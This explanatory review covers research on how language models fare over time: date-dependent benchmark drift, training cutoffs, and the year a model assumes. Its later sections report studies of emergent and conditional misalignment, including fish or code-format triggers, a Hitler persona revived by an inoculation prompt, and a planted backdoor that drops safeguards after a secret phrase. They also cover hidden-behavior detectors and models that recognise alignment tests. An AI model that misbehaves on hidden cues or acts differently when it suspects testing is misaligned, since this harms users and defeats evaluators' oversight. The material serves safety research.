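Anyone who chooses a model for its past scores is forecasting its future performance, and Thomas and colleagues measured how accurate such forecasts are. They tested 13 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Six can also reason at length before answering, and the researchers counted that mode as a separate model, for a total of 19. The tasks in the 12 datasets included classifying patents, rating the severity of software flaws, matching court opinions with the cases they cite, and answering medical questions. Each example had a date, so they scored every model separately for each year and, on most datasets, for each month.

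The first test used the score from one period as the forecast for a later one. The forecast error grew steadily as the gap between the two periods widened, both from one year to eight and from one month to 48. The largest errors grew most. Over the 48 months, the error that only one forecast in ten exceeded rose by 2.5 percentage points.

They then compared several ways of forecasting the next score from earlier ones. One used the average of all past scores, which is close to the score on an ordinary benchmark that pools questions from many years. Another used only the latest score, and a third used Chronos-2, a model built to forecast sequences of numbers. The table gives the average errors in percentage points, including those for LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems that they analyzed separately.

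| Forecast | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using only the latest score, instead of the average of all past scores, cut the error by about a third on yearly data and a fifth on monthly data. But on the 12 datasets, the average was already typically within about three points of the truth, which would be good enough for many purposes. On LiveCodeBench, the average was off by more than 15 points.

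On monthly data, methods that combine several recent months did better than using the latest score alone, as the theory of choosing a time window suggests for small samples.

Small errors can still matter when two models are close. On one dataset, which involved sorting scientific papers into subject categories by title, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average past score in all 11 years for which Thomas and colleagues made a forecast. But Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode was the best model in 10 of those years. It had overtaken Llama on newer papers, while the older papers kept Llama's average higher. Across all the datasets, forecasting yearly scores from the latest score or with Chronos-2 roughly halved the number of model choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

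With monthly data, a model's latest score predicted its next score more closely than its average did, but was worse for picking the best model. When a month's examples are hard, all 19 models score lower. Predicting that shared drop makes the forecasts more accurate but doesn't help rank the models.

Most of the test material in this study is older than the models, so their training could have covered nearly all the periods. The study therefore measures how scores vary with the date of the material, and only partly how well a model handles events after its training cutoff. Forecasts for a model in service for two years might be worse than the table suggests.

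### Scores that rise with later dates

Models don't always do worse on newer data. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol and Luna, on two datasets. In the first, the model must identify which papers belong in the missing citations of a scientific text, and both versions did worse on papers from later years. The second consists of questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. Both versions did better on the later articles.

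In both cases, the forecast error was larger when the evaluation was older. Someone relying on an old score would have been too optimistic about citations and too pessimistic about news.

Both trends could have nothing to do with GPT-5.6 being out of date. In the citation test, the model chooses from all the papers the source paper cites. If reference lists have grown longer, later examples are harder for any model because they include more wrong options. On the news questions, the model may do better on later years because the web has more text about them. Thomas and colleagues didn't isolate the causes of either trend.

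They also found a rise in a test with images. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 judged whether Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019, each with a picture and a title, were true or fake. The models did substantially better on posts from later years. Every year had equal numbers of true and fake posts, and all the posts came from before the models' training cutoff.

A document's date may also be a poor guide to the age of its contents, since a new article can cover an old subject, such as the history of India. Zhu and colleagues found that models predicted newly collected Wikipedia text about as well as older Wikipedia text, but became steadily worse on newer BBC news. They had GPT-4o classify about 500 samples from each source. About 98% of the Wikipedia samples dealt with historical matters, while 92% of the BBC samples dealt with recent ones. Scientific abstracts even became easier to predict around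 March 2024, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to people writing more like language models.

### Memorized answers and harder problems

A model may do well on old test questions because it saw the answers in training. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is designed to catch this. It contains 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, each with its contest date, so a tester can use only problems published after a model's training cutoff. It excludes the hardest contest problems and groups the rest as easy, medium or hard.

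Models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2023 did far worse on problems published after August than on earlier ones. One of them solved about 60% of the May problems from the contest site LeetCode and almost none of the September ones. GPT-4o's scores also fell, starting with LeetCode problems published around its training cutoff in late 2023.

Two comparisons suggest that this drop came from memorized LeetCode problems rather than a run of harder contests. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no such drop in the same months, as they should have if the problems had become much harder. And the models that did drop on LeetCode stayed fairly steady on problems from another site, AtCoder.

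Without such comparisons, a fall in scores around the cutoff is ambiguous. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, gave five leading models questions about real events whose outcomes became known only after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, a pattern testers usually take as a sign of memorization. This is probably because a model knows more about the months just before its cutoff, and that knowledge helps most with events soon afterwards.

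Forecasts and outcomes alone provably can't distinguish memorized answers from the legitimate advantage of useful background knowledge, however many questions the test contains. A tester who knows the model's exact training cutoff can look for a sudden jump in error there, because background knowledge should fade gradually while memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff. Another option is to compare the model with one that couldn't have seen the answers but whose knowledge fades in the same way.

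Some researchers now build models that could serve as such controls. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters, each only on text available up to a given date. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a system of separate models, each trained on text from a different period. The system leaves out any model trained on text from after the input's date.

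Even a partial memory of an outcome can make a model score much better than it should. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event then happens. Its squared error, which Zhang and Stadie use as the score, is 0.6², or 0.36. If a trace of the outcome in the training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)².

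Memorization doesn't fully explain why old LiveCodeBench scores predict new ones so poorly. Thomas and colleagues analyzed 28 models' results on a later version of the benchmark with 1,055 problems. When they counted closely related models as one, the average forecast error rose from about 8 percentage points with scores one month old to 19 with scores twelve months old. When they used only months after each model's cutoff, forecasts based on the latest score still had a 39% smaller error than forecasts based on the average of past scores.

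They also checked that the result didn't depend on a few related models, on particular months or on the number of problems per month. These checks don't hold problem difficulty constant, and changing difficulty probably accounts for an important part of the remaining effect. If contest organizers set harder problems, every model's contest score will fall, but a company whose own programming tasks are as hard as before has no reason to expect its model to get worse at them.

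### Which kinds of model lose most

*Drift Happens* compares how quickly different kinds of neural network lose accuracy. In its longest test, networks learned to tell male from female students in American high-school yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The researchers trained each network on all portraits up to a given year and tested it on later ones.

Convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate on portraits from the period they had trained on. The best got about 93% right, but their accuracy fell by nearly 14 percentage points on portraits from later years. A small multilayer perceptron, a simpler network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors, had the smallest drop, about 7 points from a starting accuracy of 69%.

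To see why, the researchers mapped which parts of the portraits most affected each network's output. As its training data grew, a convolutional network concentrated on the area around the eyes, while the perceptron used the whole image, including the background. *Drift Happens* proposes that the most useful cues in any period are also the most tied to its styles and photography, so a network that relies on them can lose more accuracy when those change. The maps fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test the individual cues.

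The convolutional networks lost more accuracy than the small perceptron, but they still did better on later portraits, getting about 79% right on average against 62%. Their lead disappeared only in the most distant years, when every network's accuracy was close to chance. A company that replaces its model every year or two would do better with a convolutional network, even though its accuracy declines faster.

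Networks that other researchers had trained on large image collections lost between 8 and 10 points. The *Drift Happens* team froze the networks' weights and trained only a final layer on the portraits. This setup may partly explain why they didn't lose more, since a network that has already learned from modern images isn't really limited to the past, even if its final layer has seen only portraits from before 1950.

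The results for text were less consistent. In predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, the networks that fitted the training years best again lost the most. In sorting scientific papers by subject, most kinds of network lost about the same small amount. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, was the steadiest on the reviews but among those that lost most on the papers, so steadiness seems to depend on the task as well as the network. The networks also differed in size, and on the portraits the smallest versions of several kinds lost less than the larger versions, so size may explain some of the apparent effect of design. None of the networks was a modern chatbot, and the results may not apply to one.

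### What accuracy leaves out

All of these studies measure either how well a model predicts text or how often it gets a task right. One of Thomas and colleagues' 12 datasets comes closest to testing conduct. The model has to summarize a medical paper in exactly three bullet points and at most 50 words, and the test checks whether it kept to that format.

Such scores mostly don't measure honesty. The news questions are scored by how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, so a model that admits it doesn't know who won an election scores zero, and so does a model that invents a winner. If a model's score fell from 60% to 50% on later questions, the extra failures could be admissions of ignorance or invented answers, and the difference would matter a great deal to users.

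Testing refusals this way has the same problem, and there is also a lack of suitable data. It would require harmful requests from many different years and a single standard for judging all the responses. The datasets in these studies consist of articles, papers, patents, reviews and contest problems, which give a model little reason to refuse.

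## Experiments on which year a model takes it to be

Tests on date-stamped material measure how well a model handles newer text, but not which date its answers assume. Assuming the wrong date can make an answer wrong even when the model has the facts. For example, to say how long ago the 2012 Olympics took place, a model needs a current year to subtract 2012 from.

A frozen model has no clock, so it can get today's date only from its input. Some developers put the date in the system prompt, and it may also appear in a retrieved web page or a user's files. If the input doesn't include the date, the model relies on patterns learned in training, which usually point to a year near the end of its training data. A user received this explanation in March 2025 in *Time craziness from the past*, a thread on Google's developer forum, after Gemini 2.5 kept giving the date as May 2024.

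### Two measures of the current year

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured these habits in two ways.

The first test infers the model's current year indirectly, by giving it a fragment such as "In 1960 there" and comparing the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, while "is," "are" and "will" count as present or future. The associative current year is the first year for which the present and future words together are more probable than the past ones. For example, if the past words are more probable after "In 2022 there" but the present and future words are more probable after "In 2023 there," the associative current year is 2023.

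In the second test, the researchers asked for the year directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" They averaged the years in the answers and called the result the declarative current year.

The associative year was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data in 13 base models, which have had general training on text but no later training in following instructions. It seems to come from how often each year appears with each tense in that data. The OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, were trained in two stages on different text. Between the stages, the associative year of the smallest model rose from 2021 to 2023. Simple counts of phrases such as "In 2022 there was" in the training text implied a similar rise, from 2020 to 2024.

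The declarative year becomes consistent only when the model learns to follow instructions. Before that training, the small model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011 and varied widely. Afterwards, they were all 2023. When the researchers removed every training example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the answers were all 2021 instead. When they added 200 to the years in the examples, the model answered 2223.

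The two years also depend on different parts of the network. In a larger OLMo 2 model, the researchers found a single direction in the activations that links a year to its tense. Copying the value along that direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another changed the tense to fit the first year. They found nothing as consistent for the declarative year, which depended on different parts of the network when the question was worded differently.

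### Effective and stated cutoffs

The associative year is a good guide to when a model's training data ends, but the model's knowledge of a particular source may be much older. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model fits best. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity.

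The training data for the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models fitted versions from 2019 best. Cheng and colleagues found two causes for such gaps. New crawls of the web pick up outdated copies of Wikipedia articles. The software developers use to remove duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions of an article can outnumber the latest one. Models trained on the Pile, an older collection that included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, did fit versions from that date best.

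Van Adrichem and colleagues compared this method with their own on the same 13 models. The effective cutoff for Wikipedia was on average 2.71 years away from the end of the training data, about three times the error of the associative year. The two methods measure different things, so the larger gap doesn't make the Wikipedia method worse. A model can fit the 2019 version of Wikipedia best even if it was trained on plenty of text from 2023. For someone asking about tax rules, the age of the version the model learned best may matter more than the date of its newest training text.

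*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models as well, using 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. An algorithm then searched for dates when the quality of the answers suddenly dropped.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Sudden drops in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
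| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 out of 2 on events before the first drop in its scores, 0.93 on events between the first and second drops, and 0.05 on later ones. Some of the first drop may reflect caution rather than ignorance, since the model declined to answer 29% of the questions about events before that drop and 47% of those about events after it.

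Models' stated cutoffs are even less reliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the date at which its answers got worse.

### Changing the year

Developers can try to bring an old model up to date by stating the date in the prompt, retraining the model or editing its weights directly. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried all three on the small OLMo 2 model. They tested prompts stating each year from 1900 to 2250, and the other two methods with eight target years.

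| Method | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Year stated in the prompt | Correct for 94.6% of targets | Correct for 1.7% of targets |
| Retraining on examples with shifted years | Within one year of all eight targets | Correct for one target of eight |
| Weight edit aimed at the declarative year | Correct for all eight targets | Wrong by 5 to 203 years |
| Weight edit aimed at the associative year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight targets |

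The 94.6% figure is for a version of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt. Without that fine-tuning, stating the year in the prompt worked for 50.7% of targets on the declarative test and 1.4% on the associative one. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave. A model told that the year was 1950 could therefore answer "1950" when asked the year and still continue "In 1990 there" with "was."

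Newer and larger models gave mixed results. Qwen3.5-27B always declared the year in the prompt, and its associative year matched that year for 53.3% of targets, the highest rate of any model. Qwen3.5-9B also always declared the year in the prompt, but its associative year matched for only 1.1% of targets. These figures include only exact matches, so a year that was off by one counted as a miss.

This matters to testers who simulate a future date by writing it in the prompt, because a correct answer to "What year is it?" doesn't prove that the rest of the model's output will fit that year. The test is still fairly realistic for a frozen model. In 2028 its weights will be the same and the date will still be supplied as text, so the associative year will lag behind in real use too. But Van Adrichem and colleagues stated the year in a single line, so their results don't show whether a long prompt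 full of newer material would move the associative year further.

They also did not test whether either year affects a model's conduct. The associative year describes only which verb a model chooses after a short fragment. A model's refusals or honesty might depend on that year, on the declarative year or on neither. Other researchers have trained models to misbehave when the prompt gives a certain year, so a stated date alone can change the conduct of a model trained that way.

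Testers also write past dates in prompts to see how well a model would have predicted events that have since happened. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prompts telling them to use only what they knew before a given date. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on questions settled before and after their real training cutoffs, but they did better on the earlier ones. Knowing the outcomes may not explain the whole gap, since Zhang and Stadie found that background knowledge also gives models an advantage on earlier questions.

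*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found that three models kept to an earlier cutoff better when the prompt included a recall step than when it asked for a direct answer. The improvement was largest when knowledge from after the cutoff was related to the question only through cause and effect.

### What a sound test of date effects needs

In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was telling them to do the work themselves. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said it had not updated the model since November 11. Some users suggested that the date might be the cause, because GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less in December.

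Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested whether the stated month affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. In a post that Willison reproduced, Lynch described giving the model the same programming task under two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other December. The 477 answers collected under each prompt averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%. Lynch calculated that a gap that large would occur less than once in four million tries if the month made no difference.

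Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that Lynch's test assumes the lengths follow a bell curve, which they did not. Arawjo used a more suitable test and found no significant difference, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* The newsletter Superhuman reported that another user claimed to have reproduced Lynch's result.

The shape of the data probably doesn't invalidate the comparison, because averages of 477 answers tend to follow a bell curve even when single answers don't. A bigger weakness is that Lynch compared only two months on one task. Any small change to a prompt can alter the length of the answers, so the difference in length might have had nothing to do with December. Lynch could have checked this by testing all twelve months on several tasks, and by changing parts of the prompt other than the date.

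In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three open-weight models the US interest rate, inflation and economic growth from a real date between 2005 and 2025, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. A second prompt had the same numbers but gave the date as February 15, 2030. Both prompts told the model to ignore everything it knew from after a cutoff three years before the real date. A model that followed this instruction should have made about the same forecasts with either date.

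They did this for 80 real dates, with 100 forecasts under each prompt. They compared the two sets of forecasts with a permutation test, which pools all 200, splits them at random into two groups thousands of times, and counts how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones. The test doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. They also set a stricter threshold for significance because they were making 80 comparisons. The real and false dates still produced significantly different forecasts for every model and all three economic measures.

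The models' explanations suggest why. When the models saw the numbers from November 2008 with the real date, they usually described the start of a recession and forecast lower figures. They put more weight on the risk of inflation when the same numbers were dated 2030. The real date apparently brought out knowledge of the financial crisis, despite the prompt's instruction not to use it.

Eliseev and Seleznev also checked whether models react to dates they know nothing about. They moved the cutoff in the prompt to August 2025 and tried forecast dates up to 2035. With some exceptions, the forecasts changed much less than they had between real and false dates. In one exception, reminiscent of the December theory, some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month. But when the researchers compared dates in the same month, its forecasts for real dates still differed from those for 2030.

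This is mildly reassuring for testers who want to simulate the future, because it suggests that the choice between 2028 and 2032 matters less than whether the date falls before or after the end of the training data. But the evidence covers only economic forecasts by three models that answer without reasoning at length first.

### Models that reject the current year

Sometimes a model won't accept the correct date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, the day before Google released it, and couldn't convince it that the year was 2025. It dismissed his evidence as an attempt to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Once it could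 search the web, it accepted the date and apologized.

Search doesn't always resolve the confusion. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, gives examples in which Gemini 3 Pro had current search results but described them in its reasoning as simulated or satirical. In one case the prompt gave the date as February 12, 2026, and the model took this in its reasoning as further evidence of a test. The model's final answers were nearly always reasonable. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when the model was asked to edit a newsletter about recent AI news, it treated the text in its reasoning as fiction set in 2025.

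People post such cases because they are strange, so the reports don't show how common they are. They do point to a problem with testing future dates. If a model takes a 2028 date as a sign of fiction or a test, its behavior may reflect that interpretation rather than anything about 2028. The same could happen in real use in 2028, because a frozen model will receive the true date in the same form as a tester's invented date today.

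Google advises developers to state the date firmly. Its template for Gemini 3 Flash, which the website Tabbit reproduces, includes the line "Remember it is 2026 this year" and gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. Together, the two dates indicate that more than a year of news may be missing from the model's training data. Tabbit adds that the application should fill in the year automatically. A year typed in by hand will be wrong from January 2027 unless the developer updates it.

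## Experiments on misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts

The stated year is only one feature of a prompt that might affect a model's behavior. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention models that researchers deliberately trained to behave differently depending on the year. Other models misbehave only when a question mentions the sea, or when the user wants the answer formatted like computer code. Such behavior is conditional, meaning that the same weights produce different behavior depending on whether the input contains some cue.

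A cue that triggers misbehavior may be rare in testing but become common because of a new product, a news story or a new group of users. A frozen model's overall failure rate then rises because the requests it handles badly make up a larger share of its traffic.

### Harmful examples mixed with harmless ones

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They named this emergent misalignment. Several remedies seemed to work, including mixing the bad examples with good ones.

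In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether such remedies remove the misbehavior or only confine it to certain contexts. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models, on recipes. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were harmless. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and collected 100 answers to each.

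When fish recipes made up 20% of the collection, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The rate was 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 0% when the user was bored on a road trip. The fine-tuned model also did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so that test wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

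The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed examples of insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models the same eight questions both in the standard test, which has no system prompt, and with a system prompt requesting the answer as text inside a Python program. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under the code-like prompt. In the standard test, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix.

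If a company uses this version of GPT-4o and one request in a thousand looks like code, those requests add about 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate of misaligned answers. If programmers adopt the product and a fifth of requests look like code, the code-like requests add about 4.5 points. The real increase would probably be much smaller, because these estimates rely on eight questions that tend to bring out misalignment, such as what the model would wish for. A request to fix a loop gives a model less opportunity to endorse extreme views.

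Averages over the eight questions also hide patterns in individual questions. On the question about a wish, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share grew. Repeated training runs gave the same pattern, so it wasn't noise. A tester using only that question could have concluded that a model trained on more insecure code was safer.

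### Further training and other remedies

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment might try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues tried this by taking models they had fine-tuned only on insecure code and training them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. Under the code-like prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate in the standard test, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

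After the further training, the rate of misaligned answers to the code-like prompt was 0.41%, far below the rates of more than 20% in the mixed models. The repair looked complete on the standard test, but it wasn't. A tester would have to know to use the code-like prompt, because even a long run of the standard test would reveal little about the remaining problem. With the code-like prompt, the tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

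Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behavior seem requested or acceptable. Researchers hope the model will then link the behavior to the instruction rather than learn to behave that way in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that this worked well when the instruction was absent, but that the instruction and prompts that only resembled it became cues for the bad behavior.

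In one experiment, a version of GPT-4.1 had learned to answer as Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format. An inoculating instruction about role-playing, used during training, suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs. When the researchers put the instruction back in the prompt, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters," also brought the persona back at substantial rates. When the inoculating instruction was worded differently, only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

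Some changes to the training reduced misalignment. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers rather than another model's, misalignment under the exact inoculating instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and it disappeared under similar and opposite instructions. The same change did little for Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training examples cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it.

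All of this was small-scale fine-tuning, and Dubiński and colleagues call it a toy setting. The closest evidence from a developer's own training methods is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. Safety training on conversations then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Many models mostly answer questions at first and get more agentic work later, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did when Google let it operate a computer. For a model like the ones in that study, this would shift use toward the context where the safety training had worked least.

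Inoculation prompting worked better in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study than in most of the small experiments, reducing emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. However, the tests in that study didn't include the inoculating instruction, so they don't show how the models would have behaved when given it.

### Harmless training data with harmful effects elsewhere

The experiments so far all began with bad examples, which a careful developer might filter out, but filtering wouldn't always be enough. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open-weight models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, then tested them in settings where the same advice would be wrong. For example, some of the training advice was to share research data and open-source code, and the test questions were about mobile app users'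 private data.

Before this training, the models gave misaligned answers to between 0.2% and 2.4% of the privacy questions. Afterwards the range was 11.9% to 31.2%. Models that had learned about choosing farm animals by sex gave misaligned answers to between 29.2% and 51.1% of questions about equality between men and women. The models' scores on three general tests of alignment and safety changed little.

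This seems to happen because the model represents the two kinds of question in similar ways, so training that changes its response to one kind also changes its response to the other. When Bakman and colleagues reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The effect was partly due to shared wording, but it persisted when they paraphrased the questions.

The researchers had designed the training data and test questions to match, so the high rates aren't much evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. They also looked for the effect in Dolly, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They picked 391 examples in which the model chooses between options for a good reason, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Models trained on these examples were more likely than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples to answer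 unfairly when asked which group of job applicants to avoid. People had written the selected examples for other purposes, so conditional misbehavior can arise without anyone intending it. But a developer would normally train on the whole dataset, where these examples might have much less effect.

### What this implies for ordinary models

These studies show that conditional misbehavior can arise by accident and can survive further training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues had already found that deliberately planted conditional behavior could survive several kinds of safety training. None of these studies shows how many ordinary models have such behavior. To estimate that, researchers would need a representative sample of released models and a way to find cues that they hadn't planted.

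The cues in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments were usually features that set the bad training examples apart from the good ones, such as fish or code. None was a date, and the results give no particular reason to expect a date to act as a cue. Real examples from after a model's release can't have been in its training data. A year could still become a cue if, say, the examples in a faulty batch all had the same date. A model might also treat all unfamiliar dates alike, as the models in Eliseev and Seleznev's forecasting experiment mostly did.

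It seems more likely that an old cue would become more common over time. This could happen just because people ask for different things, even without any new facts about the world. In the experiment with the Hitler persona, some prompts that activated it shared only a few words with the inoculating instruction. New products and jargon might therefore resemble an old cue in ways that nobody would predict.

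### Listing the cues and testing them

A developer who has the training data can reasonably reply that, if cues resemble that data, it should be possible to list the likely cues and test each one. Dubiński and colleagues used simple tests. They added a mention of fishing to the usual questions or changed the answer format, and the misbehavior appeared. Testing 200 subjects and formats, with 800 answers for each, would require 160,000 answers, which a large developer could afford.

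If the deployed system stays the same and a cue later becomes more common, the developer can reweight the old results instead of repeating the tests. A developer who finds a problem may also be able to fix it in the next model with a few targeted examples. In Bakman and colleagues' privacy experiment, adding 50 good examples from the affected setting brought misalignment back to its original level, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not.

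It is hard to know what to put on the list. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who doesn't know the misaligned training data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching through all possible cues may be impractical. Outside testers usually don't have the training data. A cue can also be a combination of features. One model in a detection study from 2026 gives slanted political answers only when a prompt includes both a claimed connection to the federal government and a request for a policy position. A list of 200 features has 19,900 possible pairs, and testing them all at the same rate would take about 16 million answers.

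### Detecting a hidden behavior without knowing its cue

If testers can't guess the cue, they may still be able to find signs of it in the model's internal activity. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to match a suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the cue, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behavior. The researchers then give both models a wide range of other prompts and look for the ones on which the two models' activity differs most.

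The method doesn't need the exact cue, because related prompts also produce large differences. For example, one suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. A neutral remark about Hogwarts might be enough to draw attention to the subject.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models' activity differed, measured either by distance or by angle. To measure success, they scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the hidden behavior all came first.

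| Hidden behavior | Random ranking | Ranking by distance | Ranking by angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops its safeguards after a secret phrase | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Censors sensitive political topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Gives a hostile reply to a word that marks deployment | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The method beat a random ranking in all these cases, but its performance varied, and the better measure differed from case to case. Someone testing an unknown model wouldn't know which measure to trust. They would also need access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders lack for most commercial models, and a comparison model that doesn't share the hidden behavior.

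The prompts also have to be close to the cue. The researchers specified a few of the pool's groups by hand, choosing groups that were related to the hidden behaviors and likely to occur in any large collection. A pool collected today might contain nothing close to a cue that involves a product from 2028. Testers could run the method again in 2028 with newer prompts if they had kept the weights.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, check individual inputs while the model is in use. They make many small random changes to copies of the model's weights and measure how each change affects its output on a new input and on a set of trusted examples. If the model uses the same internal processes for both, the effects should rise and fall together. If they don't, the model may be processing the new input in an unusual way.

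On language models with planted behaviors, this method scored at least 0.98 on a measure called AUROC, which means that an input with the cue looked more abnormal than a normal input in at least 98% of random pairs. Most of its alarms can still be false if the cue is rare, as with a filter for rare misuse. Suppose a detector of about this quality catches 90% of inputs with the cue and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If one request in 100,000 contains the cue, a million requests will produce about 9 correct alarms and 50,000 false ones.

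In early tests on image models, Keenan and colleagues' method also flagged images unlike those the model had been trained on. That could be useful, but over years of service, ordinary requests would grow less like the trusted examples, and the method might flag them just because they were new. Testers could update the trusted examples, but they would first have to confirm that the model behaves normally on the new ones.

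Most of the results for both methods come from behaviors that researchers planted. Keenan and colleagues say they use planted behaviors because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally on their own. One exception is political censorship in Qwen2.5, which no researcher planted for the experiment, and ranking by angle did poorly on it. A detector might do even worse on a behavior that arose by accident and has no sharply defined cue.

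### Being tested as a cue

Signs that the model is being tested are one possible cue, since they are present in nearly every test and rare in real use. In a test the UK AI Security Institute ran before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If the model behaves differently when it considers this possibility, the test provides very little evidence about its behavior in ordinary use.

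In real conversations, models rarely raise the possibility that they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 explicitly said it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. When a separate copy of GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test and 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

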